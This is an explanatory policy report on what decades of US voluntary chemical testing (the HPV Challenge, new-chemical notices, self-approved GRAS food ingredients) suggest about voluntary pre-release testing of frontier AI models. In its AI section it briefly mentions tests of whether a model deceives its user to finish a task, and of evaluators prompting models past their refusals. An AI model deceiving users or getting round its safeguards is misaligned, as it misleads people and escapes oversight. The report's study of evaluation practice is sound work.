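# What voluntary chemical testing programs predict for voluntary AI model testing

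## What were the chemical programs, and which AI tests are compared with them?

In a voluntary chemical testing program, a government asks chemical companies for safety data on their products instead of ordering them to supply it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run several since 1979. The largest, the High Production Volume Challenge of 1998 (the HPV Challenge), sought basic hazard data on about 2,800 HPV chemicals, which are those that companies made in or imported into the United States at a million pounds a year or more. Similarly, developers of artificial intelligence now let government agencies and outside specialists test new models before release, though no regulator orders them to. This kind of AI testing is only a few years old, but the chemical programs left decades of records on who signed up, what they delivered and how late it was. Those records are useful evidence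 of how voluntary testing turns out.

### Why the data were missing

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main US law on industrial chemicals, in 1976. When EPA began reviewing chemicals under it in 1979, about 62,000 were already in commerce, and the act did not require anyone to test them. The act's opening made it national policy that developing adequate data "should be the responsibility of those who manufacture and those who process" chemicals (U.S. Code, *Toxic Substances Control*, 2015), but its other provisions put most of the burden on EPA.

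Under section 4 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, EPA could order companies to test a chemical only by issuing a regulation, known as a test rule. It first had to find formally that existing data were too limited to determine or predict the chemical's effects, and that testing was necessary to fill the gap. It also had to find either that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" to health or the environment, or that companies produced it in substantial quantities and it reached people or the environment on a substantial scale.

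Denison (2007), in *High Hopes, Low Marks*, called this a Catch-22 because EPA had to make its case for testing a chemical while typically having little or no data about it. Richard Denison was not neutral, since he was a scientist at Environmental Defense, an advocacy group that had helped launch the HPV Challenge, but EPA's own staff described the problem in similar terms. The exposure route was also hard, though it looks easier than the risk route because production volumes are fairly simple to establish. EPA officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, that they needed to know how many workers and consumers came into contact with a chemical, whether they inhaled it or absorbed it through the skin, how much, and for how long. According to GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), EPA had to estimate most of this because measuring it for thousands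 of substances was impractical.

EPA took between 2 and 10 years to finish a test rule. By 2005 it had issued rules covering 185 of the roughly 82,000 chemicals then on its inventory. In 2007, when the law was three decades old, Denison counted about 200.

EPA also lacked some existing test results. A company had to tell EPA at once if it learned that its chemical posed a substantial risk, but it generally had no standing duty to submit tests that found no problem. EPA could demand existing studies under another part of the act, and industry representatives told GAO that this power was sufficient. EPA officials replied that writing one rule to collect old studies and then a second to order new ones was slow and inefficient.

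In 1998, EPA staff searched 11 public databases for test results on 2,863 organic chemicals that had passed the million-pound mark in 1990. They looked for data on six basic endpoints, the kinds of effect or property that a test measures. EPA's *Data Collection and Development on High Production Volume (HPV) Chemicals* (2000) reports that 7% of the chemicals had public data on all six endpoints and 43% had data on none. The industry's main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, ran its own search in 1998 and reached a similar conclusion.

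EPA based the 43% figure only on public data, and its *Status and Future Directions of the High Production Volume Challenge Program* later showed that companies held many studies they had never published. The figure is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of these chemicals that nobody had tested on any of the six endpoints. Still, an unpublished study was no more useful than a missing one to a state regulator or someone living near a chemical plant.

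### The base set and the sponsors

The six endpoints came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of developed countries. In 1990, its members agreed on a minimum list of screening tests for high-volume chemicals, called the Screening Information Data Set, or "base set". The tests cover short-term poisoning, the effects of repeated doses, harm to reproduction and development, genetic damage, harm to aquatic life, and what happens to the chemical in the environment.

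Three of the tests illustrate the level of testing. In the acute fish test, laboratory staff keep fish in water containing different concentrations of the chemical, normally for 96 hours, and work out the concentration that kills half of them. The bacterial reverse mutation test, often called the Ames test, uses bacteria with a genetic defect that stops them from making a nutrient they need. Staff expose the bacteria to the chemical and count the colonies that grow. If there are clearly more colonies than in an untreated dish, the chemical is causing mutations. In the 28-day repeated-dose test, staff give rats the chemical by mouth every day for four weeks, then examine their blood and organs for damage.

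The base set is only a first screen, which the OECD meant for sorting chemicals into those that need further work and those of less concern. It has no long-term cancer study, and Denison noted that it left out newer worries such as hormone disruption. Its great practical advantage was that everyone had agreed on it beforehand, so anyone could check a company's submission against the list for gaps.

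In the HPV Challenge, a company or group of companies sponsored a chemical by sending EPA a commitment letter that named the chemical, a technical contact and the year work would start. The sponsor then gathered existing studies, summarized each in detail, and filed the summaries with a test plan explaining how it would fill the remaining data gaps. EPA posted the plan online, and anyone could object to it for 120 days before any new testing began. The sponsor then carried out the plan and submitted the finished data set for publication.

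Sponsors could fill a data gap without running a new test by finding old studies, estimating a property from the chemical's structure, or using read-across, which means applying test results from a similar chemical. EPA encouraged these alternatives, partly to spare laboratory animals. It also asked sponsors to assess the quality of their own data.

Chemicals without a sponsor became known as orphans. EPA raised the possibility of requiring tests on them through a test rule under section 4. It was therefore backing its voluntary program with the same power whose weakness had led it to set up the program, and chemical companies could presumably see that.

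### The programs

EPA had tried voluntary testing before the HPV Challenge. In 1979 it began negotiating testing agreements with companies as a quicker substitute for test rules. A federal court in New York ruled against this practice in 1984, holding that once EPA had in effect decided that certain chemicals needed testing, the law required it to start making a rule or publish its reasons for not doing so. In 1986 EPA responded by introducing enforceable consent agreements, which companies can refuse to sign but which EPA regards as binding on those that sign. GAO found that testing under these agreements usually began in less than a year, compared with 2 to 10 years under test rules, though only for companies willing to negotiate.

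EPA followed the HPV Challenge with a more demanding pilot, the *Voluntary Children's Chemical Evaluation Program* (2000). The pilot asked the makers of 23 chemicals for exposure data and risk assessments as well as hazard data, in up to three tiers of increasing detail. EPA chose most of the 23 because monitoring had detected them both in human tissue, blood, milk or breath and in food, water or air.

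| Program | Dates | Scope | What firms were asked to do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated testing agreements | From 1979; court ruling against them in 1984 | Selected chemicals | Carry out tests agreed with EPA, in place of a test rule | GAO |
| Enforceable consent agreements | From 1986 | About 60 chemicals by 2005 | Negotiate a test program that binds the firms that sign | GAO |
| HPV Challenge | Launched 1998 | About 2,800 HPV chemicals | Sponsor a chemical and publish its base set | EPA |
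| International industry initiative linked to the OECD | Target date end of 2004 | 1,000 high-priority chemicals | Complete the base set and write a first hazard assessment | EPA |
| Children's chemical program (pilot) | Sign-up January to June 2001 | 23 chemicals | Supply hazard, exposure and risk data, with a separate commitment for each tier | EPA |
| Sustainable Futures | Announced December 2002 | New chemicals in development | Screen designs early with EPA's computer models, in return for faster review | GAO |
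| Extended HPV Program (run by industry) | Announced by 2005 | Nearly 600 chemicals that had newly reached HPV volumes | Sponsor them as in the HPV Challenge | Denison |

EPA later ran a voluntary program for nanomaterials as well.

Nearly all of these programs dealt with chemicals already on the market. An HPV chemical was by definition selling in bulk, in some cases for decades, before anyone asked for its base set. If the data came late, people lived with the chemical for longer without knowing its effects, but no product launch was delayed. When an AI model is tested before release, the developer has a release date in view, and every week of testing can push it back. The HPV Challenge is therefore good evidence on whether firms join and deliver, but much weaker evidence on how they behave when testing could delay a sale.

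New chemicals and food ingredients are closer cases for testing before sale, and in both the company chose how much to test. Under TSCA, a company had to notify EPA at least 90 days before it started manufacturing a new chemical and hand over any test results it had, but it did not have to run any tests. Food additives fall outside TSCA. US food law has long allowed a company to decide for itself that an ingredient is "generally recognized as safe" and sell it without prior approval.

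### Testing an AI model before release

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model's capabilities, behavior or safeguards before its developer releases it. This report is mainly concerned with frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability of their time. To test a capability, evaluators might measure how far the model gets in breaking into a practice computer network. To test behavior, they might check whether the model deceives its user when doing so would help it finish a task. To test safeguards, they try to prompt the model into answering requests that its developer trained it to refuse.

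Developers run many such tests themselves and report them in a system card, the document that accompanies a release. Private organizations such as METR and Apollo Research also test models by arrangement with the developer, as do government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

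CAISI's work is an example of outside testing. The developer signs an agreement and gives CAISI access to an unreleased model. Often it supplies a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement that reported more than 40 evaluations so far. The safeguards are removed because, if a model refuses to answer a question about weapons, the evaluator learns little about whether it could have answered. Specialists from other parts of government may take part, and some of the work can take place in classified settings.

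Developers choose whether to submit a model for this voluntary testing and what to do about the results. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements". Developers may still feel pressure to take part, because the government requesting the model may also be a customer or a future regulator. In September 2026, six US companies signed further voluntary commitments at the White House, in the Accord on Super Intelligence. Chemical companies also volunteered under pressure, because the government could have issued a test rule.

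The closest AI equivalent of a sponsor's published data set is an evaluation by an outsider, or at least one that the developer reports in enough detail for an outsider to judge. In-house tests that the developer doesn't publish are more like the unpublished studies in the chemical companies' files. They may be good, and the developer may well act on them, but nobody else learns anything from them.

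### Comprehensive, timely, credible

Denison graded the HPV Challenge separately on sponsorship, submissions, quality and public access. Separate grades are worth keeping because a program can do well on one measure and badly on another. Three criteria are enough to compare chemical testing with AI testing.

Testing is comprehensive if it covers the products and hazards it is supposed to cover. For chemicals, the measure is the share of the original list with a complete base set. Promised data do not count, so if firms sponsor 90 chemicals out of 100 and deliver full data on 60, the figure is 60%. For AI, the measure is the share of new frontier models that an outside evaluator tested before release, together with the range of risks the tests covered.

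Timeliness in the HPV Challenge is measured by comparing the date a sponsor delivered its data with the date it had promised. The standard should be stricter for products not yet on sale, with results required before the decision to sell. For an AI model, timeliness can be judged by how many days evaluators had with it before release, and whether they reported their findings while the developer could still change or delay it.

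A test result's credibility depends on whether someone with no stake in the product can check it. The HPV Challenge used study summaries for this, which EPA wanted detailed enough for a qualified reader to assess a study without seeing the full report. The indicator of credibility is the share of results that an independent party has produced or reviewed, with that party's conclusions made public. Applying it to AI requires knowing who ran each test, what access they had, and whether they could publish an unwelcome finding without the developer's permission.

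## How much did firms test before sale when the law did not require it?

Chemical companies usually did not test. In 2005, GAO reported an EPA estimate that most of the notices companies had to file before making a new chemical contained no test data of any type, and only about 15% contained health or safety test data.

The 15% is better evidence of how companies behaved than the 43% of HPV chemicals with no public data, because a notice had to include any unpublished results the company held. A company whose notice contained no toxicity test had almost certainly not run one.

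GAO's explanation was that companies had no incentive to test. The tests could take more than a year, while the notice period was only 90 days, and some cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Companies may also have avoided testing because they had to tell EPA about any problem they found. The delay is more relevant to AI than the cost. A few hundred thousand dollars could be a lot for a chemical that might sell in small amounts, but it is very little compared with the cost of developing a frontier model.

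### How EPA reviewed chemicals without tests

EPA made up for missing test data with a form of read-across, which predicts a chemical's hazards from data on similar chemicals. Its specialists also used computer models to estimate the new chemical's properties, along with the company's forecast of production, uses and exposure. About 20% of notices went on to a full review. EPA ended its review of most of the others after this first screening.

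If the screening raised concerns, EPA could restrict or ban the chemical until the company supplied test results. By the end of fiscal year 1992, the agency had reviewed more than 21,500 notices and acted on more than 1,800 of the new substances, or about 8%. Companies claimed some of the information in about 95% of notices as confidential, so outsiders could not see everything EPA saw.

The European Community, by contrast, required companies from 1981 to run a fixed list of tests, using prescribed methods, before selling more than one tonne a year of a new substance. The list covered physical properties, biodegradation, poisoning from a single dose, skin and eye irritation, allergy, a 28-day repeated-dose study, mutation tests, and short-term harm to fish and water fleas. A company could sell anywhere in the Community 45 days after a national authority received its complete file. Authorities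 could ask for more tests at 10 tonnes a year, and further testing became compulsory at 100 and 1,000 tonnes.

### Checking the predictions against real tests

European authorities therefore held measured results for the kind of chemical that EPA was judging mostly by structure. In 1989 an OECD workshop recommended comparing EPA's judgments with those results, and 107 companies agreed to let EPA see their confidential data. EPA (1993) published the outcome in *U.S. EPA/EC Joint Project on the Evaluation of (Quantitative) Structure Activity Relationships*.

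The study covered 144 chemicals. In autumn 1991 the European Commission sent EPA each chemical's name, physical form, melting point and, if the file described it, its use. EPA treated these submissions like ordinary new-chemical notices and delivered its predictions in March 1992. The Commission sent the test results in April, so EPA could not have adjusted its predictions to fit them.

| Property or effect | Agreement with European data | Notable errors |
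|---|---|---|
| Tendency to dissolve in fat rather than water | About 60% | The method did not suit some classes of chemical |
| Vapor pressure | 63% | Many mismatches came from how the Europeans had measured it |
| Solubility in water | 68% | As above |
| Biodegradation | 93% | The two sides defined it differently |
| Acute effects, including irritation and allergy | 78–88% | EPA rated as low concern 18 of the 21 chemicals that Europe classified as harmful or toxic if swallowed |
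| Mutations | 94% (US count) or 87% (European count) | EPA rated six chemicals with positive tests as low concern |
| Harm to organs from repeated doses | 57% | EPA underestimated 29% of chemicals and overestimated 13% |
| Short-term harm to fish | 82% | EPA overestimated more often than it underestimated |
| Short-term harm to water fleas | 71% | Errors ran about equally in both directions |

For physical properties and for fish and water fleas, a prediction agreed with the laboratory result if it was within about a factor of ten. The two mutation figures differ because EPA staff counted 12 mismatches in their own favor, judging that the negative laboratory tests had probably missed a real effect.

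Several of the percentages overstate how well EPA predicted, because most of the chemicals were of low concern and EPA could score well by predicting low concern. For skin allergy, its predictions matched the tests on 117 of 140 chemicals, or 84%. Predicting that none of the 140 caused skin allergies would have scored 80%. EPA missed 19 of the 28 chemicals that European authorities classified as causing skin allergies. However, this was a hard test for EPA, which did not normally predict allergy or irritation when it reviewed a new chemical.

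Repeated-dose toxicity is a fairer test because EPA predicted it routinely. EPA's published health-effects tables show that its staff rated 100 chemicals as low concern. The European data put 15 of those 100 at moderate concern or higher. European authorities had classified eight chemicals in the whole sample as dangerous on repeated exposure, and six of the eight were among those 15.

The comparison also exposed a weakness in the European list. EPA's specialists flagged 66 chemicals for possible effects that the list did not cover, mainly cancer, harm to reproduction or development, and nerve damage. Nobody had tested for most of these effects, so the study could not show whether EPA was right. The European side called the number a "considerable source of disquiet" and was already planning to add a screening test for reproductive harm.

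Europe still kept its tests. Its officials were willing to consider predictions for biodegradation and for short-term harm to fish and water fleas, but not as a replacement for the irritation, allergy or repeated-dose tests. They also objected that twelve national authorities had to apply the same rules in the same way, whereas the American method relied on a group of skilled experts who had worked together in one agency for years.

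### Was the American system good enough?

EPA told GAO that its models were cautious, making false alarms more likely than missed hazards. The joint study supports this for fish, but for organ damage from repeated doses, EPA underestimated the hazard 42 times and overestimated it 19 times. Over half of the underestimates were small, with EPA predicting "low" where the tests indicated "low-moderate", and the sample contained more pesticides and drug ingredients than EPA was used to. Still, in its part of the conclusions, EPA advised caution in interpreting its repeated-dose predictions and said it should consider requiring a repeated-dose test where it expected moderate or higher exposure.

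Later checks of the models were limited. In 2001 the chemical company PPG Industries compared their predictions with test results for polymers. The models did very well on rainbow trout but were wrong about algae growth in about a quarter of cases. In 2005 EPA officials said that nobody had validated the models' overall accuracy for regulatory purposes, but still considered the models effective for screening.

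Industry's main argument, as its representatives told GAO, was that some chemicals have short commercial lives, so companies need quick decisions in order to innovate. The numbers of new chemicals are consistent with this. By 1992 US companies had started making more than 7,500 of the chemicals they had notified EPA about since 1979, while the European scheme had received only several hundred notifications in its first eight years, according to EPA. But the gap exaggerates the effect of compulsory testing, because Europe exempted many polymers and anything sold at a tonne a year or less, while the American rule applied at any volume. The figures also do not measure how many useful chemicals the European tests kept off the market.

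Later controls were the weakest part of the defenders' case for the system. EPA could act if a chemical proved more dangerous or more widely used than expected, but it based its exposure estimates on the company's forecast of volumes and uses, and the company was generally free to exceed that forecast once production began. The company had to file again only if EPA had issued a special rule for that chemical, which it did for a small percentage of new chemicals. If EPA had imposed no controls before manufacture started, it could no longer use its new-chemical powers on that chemical and had to use the slow procedures for existing ones. The European tonnage steps dealt with the same problem automatically, because a chemical that sold well triggered more testing.

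Congress amended TSCA in 2016 to require EPA to decide on each new chemical before manufacture can start, and REACH has replaced the earlier European scheme. US companies still do not have to run a fixed set of tests before filing a notice.

### Food ingredients that companies approve themselves

US companies can judge the safety of many food ingredients themselves, without notifying the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A 1958 law requires the FDA to approve food additives before sale, but exempts substances that qualified experts generally recognize as safe for their intended use (GRAS substances).

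The economic analysis in FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, which accompanied a 2026 proposal to change the system, explains that a GRAS use must meet the same safety standard as an additive, a reasonable certainty of no harm. The evidence must be of the same quantity and quality, and the data needed to establish safety must be public. But if a company never contacts FDA, nobody checks whether it has met these conditions.

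Companies may notify FDA voluntarily, and by March 2025 the agency had filed more than 1,200 notices about human food. FDA does not know how many other ingredients are on sale without a notice. Henderson (2026) reports in *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notifications for Ingredients Introduced to U.S. Food Supply* that the agency relied on a 2011 estimate of about 1,000. Companies submitted roughly 450 decisions to FDA between 1997 and 2012, so if the estimate is about right, they left around two decisions undisclosed for every one they disclosed. This ratio is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but FDA is poorly placed to judge the safety of ingredients it does not know about.

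*Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food* (Neltner, Alger and colleagues, 2013) examined 451 disclosed decisions using conflict-of-interest criteria from an Institute of Medicine committee. Company employees made 22% of the decisions, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013). Employees and consultants chosen by the companies together made more than 35%, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Study Finds Widespread Conflicts of Interest in Food-Safety Decisions* (2013).

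Expert panels made most of the remaining decisions, but the same people often sat on them. Thomas Neltner, the lead author, told HealthDay that three-quarters of the panels included at least one of the same ten people, and that one person had sat on 44% of them. Neltner directed a food additives project at Pew, which was campaigning on the issue, but a critic could check these counts against the notices.

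NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study* quotes an industry commentator who replied that the critics should be pleased to see an eminent toxicologist, who had edited one of the field's leading journals, on the panels. He also defended evaluation by company staff as a step before an impartial panel sees the evidence. The first point is reasonable, because few people have the expertise and companies will naturally want the best of them, but it does not address the companies' power to choose who judges their products. The second point does not apply to the 22% of cases in which a company employee made the decision.

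The study did not show that any particular ingredient was harmful. It covered only decisions that companies chose to disclose, though there is no obvious reason to expect the undisclosed ones to be more independent. Ten years later, *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023) reported that the conflicts of interest persisted.

The GRAS exemption was originally meant to spare ingredients that people had long eaten without trouble from extensive review, and it still makes most sense for these. Companies now also use it for new substances. FDA has found safety or regulatory problems with several products already on sale as GRAS, including caffeinated alcoholic drinks, the cannabis compound delta-8 THC, and dinnerware made from areca palm leaves. Controls after sale therefore work to some extent, but FDA caught these problems only after people had been exposed.

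### The 2026 proposal

Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. issued a directive on "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) ingredients in March 2025. On August 11, 2026, FDA published a proposed rule that would require companies to notify the agency of their GRAS decisions, with some exceptions. The proposal is open for comment until December 9, 2026, and notification is still voluntary. If FDA adopts the rule as proposed, companies will have 18 months to comply after it takes effect.

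The rule would end much of the secrecy but would not require FDA's approval before sale. A company could start selling an ingredient before filing its notice, or while FDA was still reviewing the notice. *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments* (Sherman, 2026) reports that FDA officials repeated at an October webinar that the exemption from premarket approval would stay. For ingredients already on sale, a company could start by filing only basic information, which FDA would publish without having reviewed the safety case.

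Masterson (2026) reported in *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications* that industry's objections concern innovation, delay and FDA's capacity. The objections about innovation and delay look weak because companies could keep selling throughout. FDA expects the rule to cost about $10.5 million to $11.7 million a year, although its upper estimate is nearly $28 million and a small firm could pay as much as $53,100. The money would mainly go to preparing and reviewing paperwork, since companies are already supposed to have the evidence. A company that found the rule very expensive might not have that evidence.

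The worry about capacity is more serious, and some of industry's critics share it. In *A Regulatory Mirage*, an analysis for the advocacy group Consumer Reports, Ronholm and Hansen (2026) cite warnings from inside FDA that the agency would need more staff to handle the extra notices. FDA would already be allowing itself 45 days to accept a notice and 180 days to answer it, with up to two 90-day extensions. An answer could take more than a year, with the ingredient on sale the whole time.

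It is also unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the rule. According to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026), FDA intends to treat a failure to notify as one factor in choosing which ingredients to review after they reach the market, but it could do so only for ingredients it knew about.

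## What did the High Production Volume Challenge deliver?

By July 2007, two and a half years after the HPV Challenge's deadline, companies had submitted what they considered final data on about half of the listed chemicals they had promised to cover (959 of 1,899). When EPA began checking final data sets, it found gaps in about three out of ten.

That was still more than EPA had managed by other means. Denison, whose 2007 report card was mostly critical, acknowledged that no earlier effort had made basic hazard data public on so many chemicals so quickly. Comparing the HPV Challenge with EPA's test rules and consent agreements, which covered 200 or so chemicals, makes it look somewhat better than it was, because those chemicals were newly tested, while most of the HPV data came from old studies and estimates.

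### One chemical's path through the program

Benzene phosphinic acid, an organic phosphorus compound, is a good example of how the process worked. *Animal Use and Lessons Learned in the U.S. High Production Volume Chemicals* (Bishop, Manuppello and colleagues, 2012) describes the case and uses it to criticize EPA. Bishop, Manuppello and their colleagues worked for People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), which campaigns against animal testing.

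After committing to the chemical, the sponsor summarized the existing studies and filed a test plan that proposed no new tests on mammals. Earlier studies had shown that the chemical, an acid, was corrosive. In animals, doses given through a stomach tube caused bleeding, tissue death and sometimes holes in the gut. The sponsor argued that this corrosion explained the chemical's toxicity, so further tests would make more animals suffer and achieve little.

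EPA posted the plan for the usual 120 days of comment, and its reviewers disagreed with the sponsor. They cited a 1981 study in which animals ate lower doses in their food for 14 days without apparent distress, suggesting that a longer study was feasible. EPA recommended a combined test for the effects of repeated doses and for harm to reproduction and development. Such a test normally uses about 580 animals.

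The sponsor did part of what EPA recommended. In 2003 it ran a 28-day repeated-dose test, which normally uses 40 animals and does not cover reproduction. The highest dose that caused no observed harm was 779 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in males and 859 in females, close to the 863 from the 1981 study. For effects on reproduction and development, the sponsor relied on a 1996 test of a similar substance, toldimfos, a method called read-across. It then filed its final summaries.

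EPA's review made a difference, since the sponsor had not planned to test at all. EPA asked sponsors to delay testing until the comment period had closed and to answer its comments within 60 days, but they had no obligation to follow its recommendations.

### The international route

Companies could also meet their commitments through an international initiative that the chemical industry's global association ran alongside the OECD's own program. The sponsor gathered the existing data, filled the gaps and drafted a hazard assessment, which the HPV Challenge itself did not require. One OECD government reviewed the draft with the sponsor. Other member governments then examined it and met to discuss it, and either agreed on it or sent it back for more work. The report became public once they agreed.

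On this route, governments had to accept the report before it counted as final, whereas a data set filed directly with EPA counted as final when the sponsor said it was. But there was less scrutiny at the start than on the direct route, because sponsors did not have to publish a test plan and the public had no opportunity to comment.

The international route was also slower. EPA reported that by July 2004, five months before the deadline, only 229 of the 974 chemicals on that route had been through an OECD meeting. Sponsors had scheduled 487 of them for 2001, but only 98 of those 487 had been through a meeting. Denison accepted that companies had less control over the timing, since a government had to review each draft first. However, EPA had told companies from the start that they could use this route only if they finished by the end of 2004.

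### Half the promised data

EPA's original list, drawn from 1990 production figures, contained 2,782 chemicals. EPA later dropped 425 of them: 327 that companies no longer made in HPV volumes, 53 polymers and inorganic chemicals that it had listed by mistake, and 45 chemicals, nearly all natural products such as sugars and oils, for which the base set would have added nothing useful. OECD governments took responsibility for another 193, which left 2,164 for industry. Companies sponsored 1,899 of these, or 88%, leaving 265 orphans.

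Denison gives the following results for the 1,899 sponsored chemicals in July 2007:

| | Direct to EPA | International route | Both routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored chemicals from the original list | 1,165 | 734 | 1,899 |
| With at least a test plan or draft report | 1,134 (97%) | 381 (52%) | 1,515 (80%) |
| With final data or an agreed OECD report | 629 (54%) | 330 (45%) | 959 (51%) |
| Without final data | 536 (46%) | 404 (55%) | 940 (49%) |

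The 51% measures how well companies kept their promises, so it excludes the orphan chemicals, which no company sponsored. With those included, the program completed its work on 44% of the 2,164 chemicals in scope.

Two other published figures for the share of chemicals with final data are 40%, from Denison's chart of the full list, and 47%, from a press release by his organization, the Environmental Defense Fund (for some years called Environmental Defense). Both probably include chemicals that governments handled. If about 160 of those 193 also had final reports, the total would be roughly 1,120, or 40% of the original list and 47% of the list without the 425 chemicals EPA dropped.

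The length of the delay depends on which EPA document one uses. The original plan had sponsors finishing by the end of 2004 and EPA publishing everything by the end of 2005, so by July 2007 sponsors were two and a half years late. A timeline in EPA's 2004 status report gave the end of 2005 as the date for submitting all data, which would make them a year and a half late.

EPA caused some of the delay. At first it usually commented on test plans within about 120 days, but by March 2005 it had reviewed only eight of 61 plans whose comment period had closed. In July 2007 it had still not commented on 31 plans, and was more than six months late on 21 of them. The average plan covered about three chemicals, so this backlog might explain around 100 of the 536 directly sponsored chemicals without final data. For most of the rest, the sponsor had filed a plan and EPA had commented on it, but the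 sponsor had not submitted final data.

Three and a half years after the deadline for test plans, companies still had not filed plans for 31 chemicals they had sponsored directly, though EPA had publicly credited them as volunteers. In 2009, EPA ranked eight chemicals as high priorities because their sponsors had never followed through, according to Denison in *ChAMP*, a post about the Chemical Assessment and Management Program, which EPA had set up to use the Challenge's data.

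### Why the official number is higher

EPA has long given a larger figure. Its web page *Data Development and Information Collection to Assess Risks*, last updated in April 2026, states that companies had sponsored more than 2,200 HPV chemicals by June 2007, about 1,400 directly and over 860 through international efforts.

The total is about right, but it includes chemicals that were not on the original list. Denison found 373 of these, of which 101 had reached HPV volumes by 1994. The other 272 were not HPV chemicals, and sponsors had typically included them because they belonged to the same chemical families as listed ones. Adding 373 to 1,899 gives 2,272, which fits EPA's figure well. EPA had openly said in its 2004 report that it made no distinction between listed and unlisted chemicals once a company had sponsored them.

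Companies had sponsored 68% of the program's original list of 2,800 chemicals. Dividing 2,200 by 2,800 gives nearly 80%, but the 2,200 includes chemicals that were not on that list. Treating sponsored chemicals as finished is a worse mistake. Denison reports that the American Chemistry Council repeatedly claimed the program had already provided complete data on more than 2,200 chemicals. Sponsors had filed final data on only about 1,195, including unlisted chemicals.

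Early publicity encouraged people to count promises. By 1999, more than 190 companies had signed up to test over 1,100 chemicals, and an attorney at the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) said these commitments alone represented "nearly 20 years' worth of progress". EDF's *Companies Volunteer Early to Fill Key Data Gaps on Over 1,100 Chemicals* also predicted that companies would finish testing in five years instead of 40. Eight years later, EDF gave the industry's final submissions an F.

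### Where the data came from

Sponsors initially proposed new tests for fewer than 10% of the data points, according to EPA statistics that Denison cites. They expected to fill 50–60% with existing studies and the remaining 30–40% with estimates from computer models or read-across from similar chemicals.

In the plans it had received by 2004, EPA counted about 11,600 existing studies, of which companies had never published 6,801 (59%). EPA called this disclosure a major success of the program, and it was probably the cheapest one, since companies only had to search their files and write summaries. It shows that a voluntary request can work well when the data already exist and the company does not mind releasing them.

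Sponsors relied on read-across more than these figures suggest. They sometimes used data from a single similar chemical, as with toldimfos, but more often they grouped several chemicals into a category whose members had similar structures and a regular pattern of properties. For example, each member might have a slightly longer carbon chain than the one before. If tests on a few members show a steady trend, the sponsor can estimate values for the untested members in between. Estimating beyond the tested range is riskier because the trend may not continue. By 2004, sponsors had put 81% of the chemicals in their test plans into categories.

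Bishop and colleagues worked out how sponsors dealt with the parts of the base set that could require animal tests. They examined 428 test plans covering 1,420 chemicals, using documents available in January 2010:

| How sponsors met the requirement | Share of animal-test endpoints |
|---|---|
| Read-across from similar chemicals | 55% |
| Existing tests | 27% |
| Practical reasons for not testing, such as a chemical that explodes or reacts with air | 9.2% |
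| New animal tests | 6.6% |
| Methods that use no animals | 1.2% |
| Exemption for chemicals used only in closed systems to make other chemicals | Under 1% |

Existing tests make up a smaller share here than in EPA's statistics, partly because Bishop and colleagues left out endpoints that don't require animal testing, such as melting point and breakdown in the environment.

Whether 55% is too much depends on how good the categories were. Sponsors had to explain why the chemicals in a category should behave alike, and EPA planned to judge from the final analysis whether the category had "held". Similar structure does not guarantee similar toxicity, as EPA's weak predictions of organ damage in the joint US–European study had shown.

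Denison also worried that a company could accept an estimate that cleared its chemical and pay for a real test only when the estimate looked bad. He did not claim to have found any company doing this. As a safeguard, he proposed requiring companies to report every result from every method they tried.

### What reviewers thought of the plans

By July 2007, EPA, Environmental Defense, or both had reviewed 404 of the test plans, and at least one of them had asked for more testing or more information on 336 (83%).

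That percentage overstates the problem, because it includes plans for which a reviewer only wanted missing details about an old study, and one objection from either reviewer was enough. Both reviewers raised this kind of concern on 163 of the 344 plans they had both examined, or 47%. They agreed less often about categories. At least one reviewer disagreed with the sponsor's reasoning in 59 of 130 cases (45%), but both did so in only 17 of 101 (17%). This is good evidence that many plans were incomplete, but weaker evidence that sponsors applied read-across too broadly.

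Environmental Defense also graded each test plan it reviewed, with an A worth 4. The average grade fell from 3.4 in 2001 to 2.8 in 2002 and 2.4 in 2003, stayed near that level for two years, and dropped to 1.8 in 2006. Denison (2008) suggested test plan "fatigue" as the cause, with a question mark, in the slide presentation *Recent U.S. EPA Initiatives on Chemical Testing and Assessment*. Grades may also have fallen because plans from the most diligent companies and for the best-studied chemicals came first.

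These grades deserve less weight than the counts because they are one advocacy group's judgments of initial plans, which many sponsors revised after receiving comments. The 2006 average is also probably based on few plans, because by July 2004 sponsors had already filed plans for 92% of the chemicals they were sponsoring directly. Still, the downward trend is plausible, and most of the fall happened in the early years, when there were many plans to grade.

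EPA's requests for specific tests are better evidence of a reviewer's influence. Bishop and colleagues found that EPA asked sponsors for 154 animal tests beyond those in their plans. Sponsors agreed to 75 and declined 79.

Sponsors refused large tests about as often as small ones, turning down 46 of the 90 combined tests, which use about 580 animals each, and 29 of the 58 fish tests, which use 60 each. If saving money had been their only motive, they would probably have refused the large tests more often. Sponsors backed some refusals with scientific arguments. For a group of fragrance and flavor chemicals related to substances in fruit and vegetables, EPA wanted a developmental study using more than 1,000 animals, and the sponsor instead supplied a fuller analysis of a 1986 study on hamsters.

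EPA was in effect an adviser, and sponsors sometimes ignored it even when it asked for less testing or fewer animals. It told them that 49 of their proposed tests were unnecessary, and they ran 12 of these anyway. In another 62 cases, EPA recommended a test that would use fewer animals or none, and sponsors kept their original choice in 21 of them.

### The case against more animal tests

Animal-welfare groups had a serious argument for filling data gaps without new tests. A full set of separate animal tests on one chemical could use 60 fish and up to 2,480 mammals. Bishop and colleagues calculated that testing all 1,420 chemicals this way would have taken about 3.5 million animals, or 994,000 if sponsors had used combined tests. They estimated that the actual number was about 127,000.

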